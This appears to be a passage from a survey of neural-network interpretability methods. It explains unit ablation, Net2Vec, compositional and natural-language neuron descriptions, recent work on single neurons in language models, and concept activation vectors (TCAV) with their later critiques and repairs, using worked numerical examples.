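When several units respond to the same concept, removing just one may not reveal that the network uses that concept. Suppose units 1 and 2 both respond to lamps, and the later layers compute $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$. When both activations are 1, the result is 1. Removing either unit leaves the result at 1, so both would seem unimportant if tested separately, but removing both lowers it to 0. Similarly, in a generator, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a kitchen picture would have a large window, yet the generator also produced large windows while that unit was inactive.

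Removing a unit can also exaggerate its importance by creating unnatural activations. If a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, the later layers have never received a zero from it. Setting it to zero removes the variation, which might carry information, but also a constant 4 that those layers depend on, so the output could change even if the variation was useless. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem, but the layer's activations may still form a combination that no real image produces.

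A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the remaining units lack the information. Earlier work on compressing networks had removed many units and recovered the accuracy by retraining. The ski resort result therefore shows only what this trained network relied on.

Removing a unit also does not confirm its label. If the "snow" unit responded to any white surface, removing it could reduce the classifier's accuracy at recognizing ski resorts just as much. Removing units from an image generator gives better evidence because the change is visible. When trees vanish and buildings stay, readers can see that the removed units contributed to the trees.

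### Learning weights over many units

If several units share a concept, a combination of them should match it better than any one alone. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this on the 682 concepts in Broden with pixel outlines. For each concept, they learned one weight $w_k$ per unit in a layer and predicted the concept's outline as

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right).$$

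The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 wherever unit $k$ exceeds its top-0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and values above one half count as part of the concept. For comparison, they found the best single unit on the same training images and tested both on new images. They also trained classifiers on average activations to predict whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image.

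In AlexNet's conv5, the learned weights matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when outlining them and for 88.1% when classifying images. For some colours, they did up to four times as well. Most failures involved concepts with few examples or very small objects. Of the 133 concepts on which the conv5 classifiers did worse than the best single unit, 103 had at most 20 training images, so the weights probably fitted quirks of those images.

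Outlining concepts worked best with eight units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Individual units also contributed to several concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helped to outline all three animals but was not specific to any of them.

In networks trained without human labels, combinations of units scored five to six times as high as single units, compared with two to four times as high in ordinary classifiers. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in networks trained without labels, perhaps partly because their object concepts are spread over more units.

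For about 82% of concepts in conv5, units that matched the concept better on their own tended to receive larger positive weights, so single units were still relevant. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison gives the combination an advantage, because it has 256 adjustable weights while the alternative is limited to one selected unit. Testing on new images guards against memorised examples, but it can't rule out the general problem with probes, which is that training may have assembled a concept from parts that the network never combines.

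### Logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still labeled single units but let each label combine Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They scored each formula by its IoU with the unit's mask.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 500 pixels, "water" covers 2,000, and they share 400. The score for "water" is 400/2,100, or 0.19. If 1,200 of the water pixels are blue, and only 50 of those lie in the mask, then "water AND NOT blue" covers 800 pixels and shares 350 with the mask. Its score is 350/950, or 0.37, so the longer label describes the unit much better.

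There are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept and keep the best ten.
2. Combine each formula kept so far with further concepts.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average score rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was expected, because the search can always fall back on a shorter formula. Individual examples are more informative than the average. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-concept formula covering pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluding football fields scored 0.17. It showed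 that the unit detects sports grounds more generally.

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 random units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. In some of these, the words had no obvious common theme. The unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. As with the cat-and-car unit, these figures depend on whether the person looking can find what the images share.

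They also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Several of its units followed crude rules, such as activating when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. This network tended to be less accurate when units with high-scoring formulas were active ($r = -0.60$), so a unit that is easy to explain can be a sign of a bad shortcut. The scene classifier tended to be more accurate when such units were active ($r = 0.31$).

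The original formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the activations into ranges and found a formula for each. Beam search can also miss the best formula by dropping a candidate that would have improved later. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced a search guaranteed to find the best formula. Both methods still need images with annotated concepts. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for descriptions of units, notes that this requirement makes compositional explanations suitable mainly for convolutional units.

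### Descriptions in ordinary words

Hernandez and colleagues removed the fixed vocabulary altogether with MILAN, a system they introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). They took about 20,000 units from seven vision networks and showed people the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Three people described each unit, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. A captioning model trained on these estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for the highlighted regions $E$. A second model estimates $p(d)$, the probability of the same description for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest score:

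$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has probability 0.10 for a given unit and 0.05 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001. Ordinary captioning would output "animals". With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value Hernandez and colleagues used, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.43, so MILAN would output "grass near animals". Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would penalise common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions would no longer read like normal English.

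To test MILAN, the researchers held out one network at a time and compared the descriptions of its units with those people had written, using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning between texts:

| Network held out | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
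| ResNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

This comparison favours systems whose output reads like human writing over those that produce strings of ANDs and ORs. Even so, MILAN's advantage over plain captioning suggests that the second term helps. MILAN's errors include describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and using vague phrases such as "similar color patterns". Written text in images had misled a classifier, and Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to find units that responded to it. Deleting those units made the classifier more robust, which supports MILAN's descriptions of them.

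Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided collecting descriptions. They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions to give similar vectors to an image and a text that belong together. For each unit, they recorded its average activation on every image in a collection. They then compared these activations with how well each of the 20,000 most common English words fits each image according to CLIP. A word $t$ receives the score

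$$\log \prod_x \left[1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\right] - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that strongly activate unit $k$. Membership in this set is a matter of degree. An image that certainly doesn't belong contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect, while one that certainly belongs contributes $p(t \mid x)$, the probability that the word fits it. An image with a membership of one half and a $p(t \mid x)$ of 0.2 contributes 0.6. As in MILAN, the last term penalises words that would fit almost anything.

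Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on output units, whose correct labels are the names of their classes. For a ResNet-50 trained on objects, the similarity between the label and the class name averaged 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. In a scene classifier, with both methods choosing from the same words, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the units tested and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection used the outlines. Output units are an easy case because training forces each one to match a nameable class. For 500 random units, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time.

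Later evaluations have been less favorable to both the systems and the tests. *DeViL* (2023) trained a new system and a general captioning method, ClipCap, on MILAN's own collection of descriptions. The new system averaged 0.382 on BERTScore and ClipCap averaged 0.381, both ahead of MILAN's 0.362. But all three scores measure agreement with descriptions by people who saw only a unit's top 15 images. A description can fit those images and still be too broad, as the "pet" and "animal" example from Oikarinen and colleagues showed.

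### The return to single units in 2026

By 2023, many researchers had given up on labelling single units in language models. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

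In October 2026, Cammarata argued that this had been a mistake. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributed the difference to better tools and newer models, but acknowledged that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general.

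In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether those weak activations matter. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes each token (a word or piece of a word) with only some of its groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, a label that covers only the strong ones is less of a problem than it seemed. The paper also reports that written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, so an overly broad description could also do well. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

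inneratom-ai recounted the neurons in the same model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it is active for every token. Including it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, a person could not read an explanation that long.

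Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John", as in "John the Ripper" and the Gospel of John. By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is compatible with the earlier finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because that finding was about what activates neurons, not what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. So even a neuron with a readable meaning may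 not be enough on its own to represent a fact, much as in *Net2Vec*.

Sparse autoencoders may also have less of an advantage than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the autoencoders do. But sparsity doesn't guarantee that the labels hold on unfamiliar inputs. In a response to the Goodfire work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from and proposed testing nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The concern is reasonable, because many units in the scene classifier changed label when Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the images.

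In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text and to steer what models write. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

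## Concept activation vectors: a direction learned from examples (2017 to 2018)

Network Dissection can test only for concepts already marked in a large collection of photographs. A concept activation vector (CAV) needs just a few dozen example images, and the user can choose the concept after the network has finished training. *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) gave the method its final form. TCAV is short for "testing with concept activation vectors".

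A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in one layer's activation space that separates images with a concept from images without it. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class. One motivation was that attribution maps show only which pixels matter. They cannot show how much gender affects an image classifier's "doctor" output, because gender is not one of the classifier's inputs.

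### From example images to a direction

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The first half of the method has four steps:

1. Collect a set $P$ of images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set $N$ of random images.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network, and record the layer's activation vector $f(x)$ for each image $x$.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.
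4. Take the classifier's weights $v$ as the CAV.

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write the third step as

$$\min_{v,\,b} \sum_j L\big(y_j,\; v \cdot f(x_j) + b\big),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for images in $P$ and 0 for images in $N$, and $L$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The classifier's boundary consists of all activation vectors $h$ with $v \cdot h + b = 0$. For any two points $h_1$ and $h_2$ on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives $v \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = 0$. The CAV is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, and it points to the side with the concept images.

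This is a linear probe like Alain and Bengio's, with the concept as its label. For the fifth layer of Places-CNN, before pooling, the CAV would have 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 weights, one for each activation. With so many weights and only 100 images, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if both sets are random. The classifier therefore has to be tested on images it wasn't trained on.

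In 2017, Kim and colleagues ran this test at each layer of GoogLeNet, using 30 to 500 images per concept. At many layers, the classifiers accurately distinguished each concept from others of its kind, such as stripes from dots and zigzags. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. These results show which layers a concept can be decoded from, but not whether the network uses it.

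A CAV also captures whatever else the example images share. To see what their CAVs represented, Kim and colleagues used DeepDream, a technique that alters an image step by step to increase its activation along a chosen direction. The pictures for "knitted" and "corgi" were easy to recognise, but those for "zebra" also contained textures like water, trees and grass, probably because these appear behind zebras in photographs. The colour CAVs produced many unrelated textures.

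As a simpler check, the researchers recommend sorting a class's images by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When they sorted photographs of corgis by "striped", the top images had a striped tube or vertical blinds in the background.

### From a direction to a score

The second half of the method tests whether the direction matters to the output. Let $g_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of image $x$ to the concept is the slope of this score along the CAV:

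$$s(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k\big(f(x) + \varepsilon v\big) - g_k\big(f(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which the slope is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : s(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

As an example, take a layer with two units, a "striped" CAV of (0.8, 0.6) and four photographs of zebras:

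| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.16 + 0.36 = 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | No |
| 4 | (0.1, 0) | 0.08 + 0 = 0.08 | Yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so the fourth photograph counts as much as the first, although its sensitivity is less than a sixth as large. If the third sensitivity were −20 instead of −0.2, the average would fall from 0.145 to about −4.8, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. A score near 1 therefore means that the concept raises the class score consistently, but possibly only slightly. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that one could use the magnitudes as well.

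The 2017 version instead added the whole CAV to the activations, ran the remaining layers, and counted the images for which the probability of the class rose. Kim and colleagues admitted that this was somewhat ad hoc, because the length of the CAV depends on how the classifier was trained. The final version avoids this problem because lengthening a CAV cannot change the sign of a slope.

A slope, however, describes only the effect of very small changes. If the zebra score is $\min(1, h)$, where $h$ measures stripes, then a zebra with $h = 2$ has a slope of zero and does not count towards the TCAV score, even though removing its stripes would lower the zebra score from 1 to 0.

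Because the method uses the gradient, it measures whether a concept affects the output, which a probe does not. In the earlier example of a bedroom score $S = 3h_1 + 0h_2$, unit 2 responds to lamps but has no effect on the output. The gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so a CAV of (0, 1) for "lamp" has a sensitivity of zero on every image, and the TCAV score is correctly 0. The score can mislead if the CAV doesn't match the concept. If most of the lamp examples are photographs of bedrooms, for instance, the classifier might learn the CAV (0.6, 0.8) instead. Every image would then have a sensitivity of 1.8 and the TCAV score would be 1, so the user would wrongly conclude that lamps affect the output.

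### The significance test

Even a meaningless direction can produce a high score. In 2017, Kim and colleagues compared the zebra class with several textures and found a high score for "lace-like". When they trained CAVs to separate one random set of images from another, the scores were often high too. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction will usually have some small component along whatever raises the zebra score. The count uses only the sign of that component for each image, so even a small component can produce a high score if it is positive on most images.

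The 2018 paper therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time, which gives 500 CAVs and 500 TCAV scores for the same concept. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. If it does not, the user discards the concept.

The value of 0.5 follows from symmetry. If both sets of images are random, swapping them turns $v$ into $-v$, which reverses the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. The two scores are equally likely, so the average is 0.5, although a single score can be far from it. The 2017 version applied the same idea differently, by comparing 50 to 100 CAVs for a concept with CAVs trained only on random images. This comparison ruled out "lace-like" for zebras but not "striped".

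However, with 500 runs, even a small difference from 0.5 is enough to pass the test. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, the standard error is $0.10/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.0045$, and the average lies more than four standard errors above 0.5. The result would be highly statistically significant, but the concept would raise the class score for only about 52% of the images.

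The runs also use the same concept images and differ only in their random images, so any quirk the concept images share affects all 500 scores in the same direction. For this reason, even 50 photographs picked at random and labeled as a concept could pass the test. Comparing the average score with that of random CAVs does not help, because the random CAVs should also average about 0.5. Collecting a second set of concept images and repeating the whole test would be a better safeguard. Later researchers studied how much the scores vary and proposed other ways to estimate the direction.

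### Relative CAVs

A relative CAV uses images of a second concept, instead of random images, as negative examples. The user trains the classifier to tell images of concept $C$ from images of concept $D$, which gives a direction from $D$ towards $C$. This is useful for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, because CAVs trained against random images would mostly capture the hair that both concepts share. With more than two concepts, the negative examples for each one are the images of all the others.

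A CAV's meaning depends partly on the examples it is trained against. Kim and colleagues trained one "striped" CAV against checkered and knitted textures. When they sorted photographs by this CAV, the lowest-ranked images showed checkered or knitted patterns rather than plain surfaces.

When only two concepts are compared, swapping $C$ and $D$ reverses the CAV, so the two TCAV scores add up to 1 if no sensitivity is exactly zero. If brown hair scores 0.9, black hair must score 0.1, even if hair colour hardly affects the class. As Yeh and colleagues explain, relative scores are best for finding out which of several concepts matters most, not whether any one of them matters.

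### Expected and unexpected concepts in two classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers trained on ImageNet. Many results matched common sense. Stripes had high scores for zebras, red for fire engines and, in the 2017 version of the paper, yellow for cabs.

For the class "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the alternatives, including "bolo tie" and "lamp shade". ImageNet has no label for arms, so the researchers collected 30 pictures by hand. Engineers at Google had already noticed in 2015 that DeepDream pictures of dumbbells included an arm. TCAV quantified this association and showed that 30 pictures can be enough, at least for a concept so strongly linked to the class.

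Other results concerned gender and race, which neither network had labels for. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", Mucsányi and colleagues read the published charts as showing high scores for the concepts "East Asian" and "African". *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) had already found a similar bias with a different method, as pictures of Asian people dressed in red were often classified as ping-pong balls. The signal for race grew stronger towards the output, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

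The researchers looked at the training data to explain some of the less expected scores. "Baby" was important for "school bus", and some of the school bus pictures showed small children in front of the bus. "Red" was important for "cucumber", probably because tomatoes and carrots often appear in the same pictures. "Model women" was important for "bikini", and most pictures in that class showed professional models. Finding such patterns in training data may be the method's most practical use, since anyone can check them by looking at the pictures.

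Without such a check, the explanation remains a guess. For fire engines, green also had a high score. In their conference slides, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues suggested geographical bias, with a question mark. Mucsányi and colleagues treat the score as evidence of a strong bias towards countries whose fire engines are red or green. Trees behind the engines could also make green useful, and the TCAV score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

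A score can match common sense and still be wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in this field, where researchers judge an explanation by whether it shows what a person would have looked at. For example, a network could classify zebras by their outline, and an explanation based on stripes would still look convincing. Testing a score properly requires a network for which the right answer is known.

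### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues built such a test with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They wrote a caption, such as "cab", at the bottom of each photograph, so that a network could classify the image by the object, the caption or both. To vary how useful the captions were, they replaced some with random words. At a noise level of 0.3, for example, each correct caption had a 30% chance of being replaced. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with the captions treated differently.

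To find out what each network relied on, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. Its accuracy should fall if it had learned to use the captions and stay high if it had learned to use the pictures. This gave an approximate ground truth for each class and network.

They then trained two CAVs per class, one from the class's pictures and the other from captioned images in which they had shuffled the pixels outside the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed the ground truth. For cabs, the scores correctly showed that the picture mattered more than the caption in all the networks. For cucumbers, the more important concept changed from network to network, and the scores changed with it.

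The second part of the experiment tested whether people could get the same information from attribution maps. Fifty workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each completed six tasks about a single network, covering three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and stated their confidence.

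The workers identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or favoured the wrong concept. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

These results are stronger evidence against attribution maps than for TCAV. The maps failed at a simple task, in which the two candidates occupied separate parts of the picture. But the workers in the 2018 paper never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment did not compare how well the two methods work for people. Yeh and colleagues, including Been Kim, who led the original work, later wrote that participants were almost always right when they had TCAV scores. The 2018 paper does not report such a condition, and the later account gives no figure. Even a perfect result would not mean much, because workers would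 only have to see that the score for "picture" was higher than the score for "caption".

The evidence that TCAV scores track what a network uses comes from twelve cases, covering three classes in each of four networks. The concepts were also unusually easy to separate. Captions have a fixed position and look nothing like a cucumber, whereas "striped" and "zebra" overlap in almost every photograph that shows either. The ground truth is also incomplete, because high accuracy without captions shows that the picture is sufficient, but the network might still use the caption when there is one. The experiment shows that the method can work when concepts are easy to separate, but it provides little evidence about "female" or "East Asian", for which the examples differ in many ways at once.

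Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, noted that the caption experiment had compared TCAV with the maps using people's judgements rather than a quantitative metric. They built a larger test by pasting objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, which gave 100,000 images with two labels each. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

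The ground truth is clearer here because Yang and Kim tested each network on images with either the object or the scene missing. The object network was 93.1% accurate on objects against a grey background and 9.7% accurate on scenes without objects, where guessing gives 10%. The scene network was 95.5% accurate on scenes alone and 9.8% accurate on objects alone. A sound method should therefore assign much more importance to objects in the object network than in the scene network. They used this principle to evaluate TCAV alongside six methods that score pixels.

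### Testing a medical model against a doctor's criteria

The 2018 paper also applied concept activation vectors to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. Doctors use photographs of the eye to grade it from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). They base the grade on specific signs, so researchers can compare the doctors' concepts with those the model is sensitive to. According to the conference slides, the model was 85% accurate, with high accuracy at level 4 and low accuracy at level 1.

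At level 4, the scores matched the doctor's judgment. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) spells out the abbreviations in the original chart. Three diagnostic concepts scored high: laser scars across the retina, bleeding in front of the retina or inside the eye, and new blood vessels with fibrous tissue. Venous beading, which does not indicate level 4, scored low. However, laser scars come from treatment, so a model that relies on them is partly detecting that another doctor has already found the disease. This would not help an untreated patient.

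At level 1, a type of aneurysm that the paper calls HMA had a fairly high score, although doctors associate it with a higher level. Kim and colleagues connected this to the model's known tendency to grade level 1 images as level 2. The doctor who worked with them said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the TCAV score. A high TCAV score for level 1 means that more HMA would raise the model's level 1 score, which on its own would push images towards level 1, not level 2. The error would make sense if HMA raised the level 2 score even more, but the TCAV score for level 1 doesn't measure that. The researchers also didn't reduce the model's sensitivity to HMA to see whether the errors became rarer. One expert's reaction shows that a doctor can understand the output and form a hypothesis from it, but not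 that the hypothesis is correct or that other doctors would agree.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, did a similar study with public data. They used a DenseNet that was 81.2% accurate overall, but 62.3% accurate when every severity level counted equally. For each of six signs, they took 45 images with the sign and 20 different sets of 45 images without it. They also balanced the other signs between the two groups, which reduces the risk that a CAV captures another sign that tends to appear with the intended one.

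Their results at level 1 were closer to the textbook description. Microaneurysms, the only sign that should be present at that level, had the highest score. At level 4, new blood vessels ranked first, as expected. At level 2, however, the highest score was for IRMA, a vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several of the level 2 images contained IRMA and that the model had graded several level 3 images as level 2. This misgrading would be expected from a model that treats IRMA as a sign of level 2.

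Both studies have a weakness in how they judge TCAV. The researchers take scores that match medical guidelines as support for the method, but when the scores don't match, they look for an error in the model or an oddity in the data. An error in TCAV itself could produce the same mismatch. Storås and Sundgaard had not yet asked ophthalmologists for feedback, and they named this as the next step.

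## Tests and repairs of concept activation vectors (2019 to 2026)

Since 2019, researchers have looked for errors in TCAV, often by testing it on networks for which they knew the right answer. They found several, and most of the proposed repairs fix only one.

### Weights that point the wrong way

The classifier weights that make up a CAV need not point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two units with the activations

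$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is 1 for striped images and 0 for others, and $d$ is a distractor, such as brightness, that varies independently of the stripes. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the CAV is (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image raises $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). The classifier needs its second weight only to subtract the brightness.

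This can reverse a TCAV score. If the class score is $x_1 + 2x_2$, its gradient is (1, 2) for every image. The slope along (1, 0) is 1, so stripes raise the class score. But the slope along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a TCAV score of 0 instead of 1.

Pahde and colleagues proposed pattern-based CAVs in 2022 to avoid this problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the formula as

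$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)},$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $q$ is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest. In the example, $x_2$ does not vary with the stripes, so the result is (1, 0). If a share $p$ of the images has the concept, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ and the variance equals $p(1-p)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept. The pattern-based CAV is therefore just the difference of the two averages, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$.

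FastCAV, which Schmalwasser and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts the average of all the examples instead. From the formulas that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, give for both methods, it follows that

$$v_{\text{fast}} = \mu_+ - \frac{n_+\mu_+ + n_-\mu_-}{n_+ + n_-} = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

with $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of examples. FastCAV thus gives a shorter vector in the same direction, and because a TCAV score depends only on signs, the two methods always produce the same score. Both are quick because they need averages instead of a trained classifier. The second half of TCAV, which computes a gradient for every image, takes as long as before.

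Averages also vary less from run to run. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compared them with support vector machines, linear classifiers whose boundary depends mainly on the examples closest to it. Pattern-based CAVs gave TCAV scores with a smaller spread in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. One test used networks that classify hair as blond or not. About 99% of the blond people in the photographs wear no necktie, so a necktie should count towards "not blond". In a DenseNet's last layer before pooling, the scores from support vector machines averaged 0.452 with a standard deviation of 0.340, which was not significant. The pattern-based scores were 1.000 in every run.

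Stable scores can still come from a wrong direction, because a difference of averages contains everything that differs between the two sets. If the striped images in the example are also brighter by 0.5 on average, the pattern-based CAV becomes (1.5, 0.5), while the classifier still measures the stripes exactly. Delzer and Bender recommend taking both sets from a single class, so that the features that define the class do not enter the CAV. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automatically cuts the concept out of its background before averaging. It also checks each CAV by measuring how closely the activations of new examples align with it.

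### Votes that flip near zero

A TCAV score counts the images with a positive slope, so each image casts a yes-or-no vote. Schnoor and colleagues analysed what this does to concepts that hardly matter. For a single image, they model the measured slope as normally distributed around its true value $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV. The probability of a "yes" is then

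$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a neutral concept, $\mu = 0$ and the probability is one half, however many examples the user collects. The CAV itself settles down, but the vote remains a coin toss. For a concept with a weak effect, more data does help, though slowly. With $\mu/\sigma = 0.02$, the vote is right 58% of the time with 100 examples and 98% of the time with 10,000.

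The usual remedy is to train many CAVs and average their scores. If the total number of examples is fixed, they must be split into batches, which makes each CAV noisier. Suppose one CAV trained on all the examples would give a "yes" with probability $\Phi(2) = 0.98$. Splitting the examples into four batches lowers the probability for each CAV to $\Phi(1) = 0.84$, so the average moves towards 0.5.

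Schnoor and colleagues instead train one CAV on everything and replace the votes with graded ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{s_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $s_i$ is the slope for image $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard error, which reflects how much the CAV would vary with other examples. The four zebra photographs from the earlier TCAV example had slopes of 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.08. If every standard error is 0.2 and $\kappa = 1$, their votes become 0.99, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.66, and the score is 0.66 instead of 0.75. Each of these votes is the probability that the true slope is positive, under the normal model with no prior preference for either sign. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary score. A suitable smaller value reproduces the average over batches, with about a third less variance.

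The researchers tested this on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten classes and 40 to 400 examples. They redrew the examples 250 times for each setting. Ordinary TCAV had the most variable scores throughout. The graded scores put the concepts in almost the same order as the original scores, so the repair mainly shows how far to trust a score and seldom changes which concept comes first.

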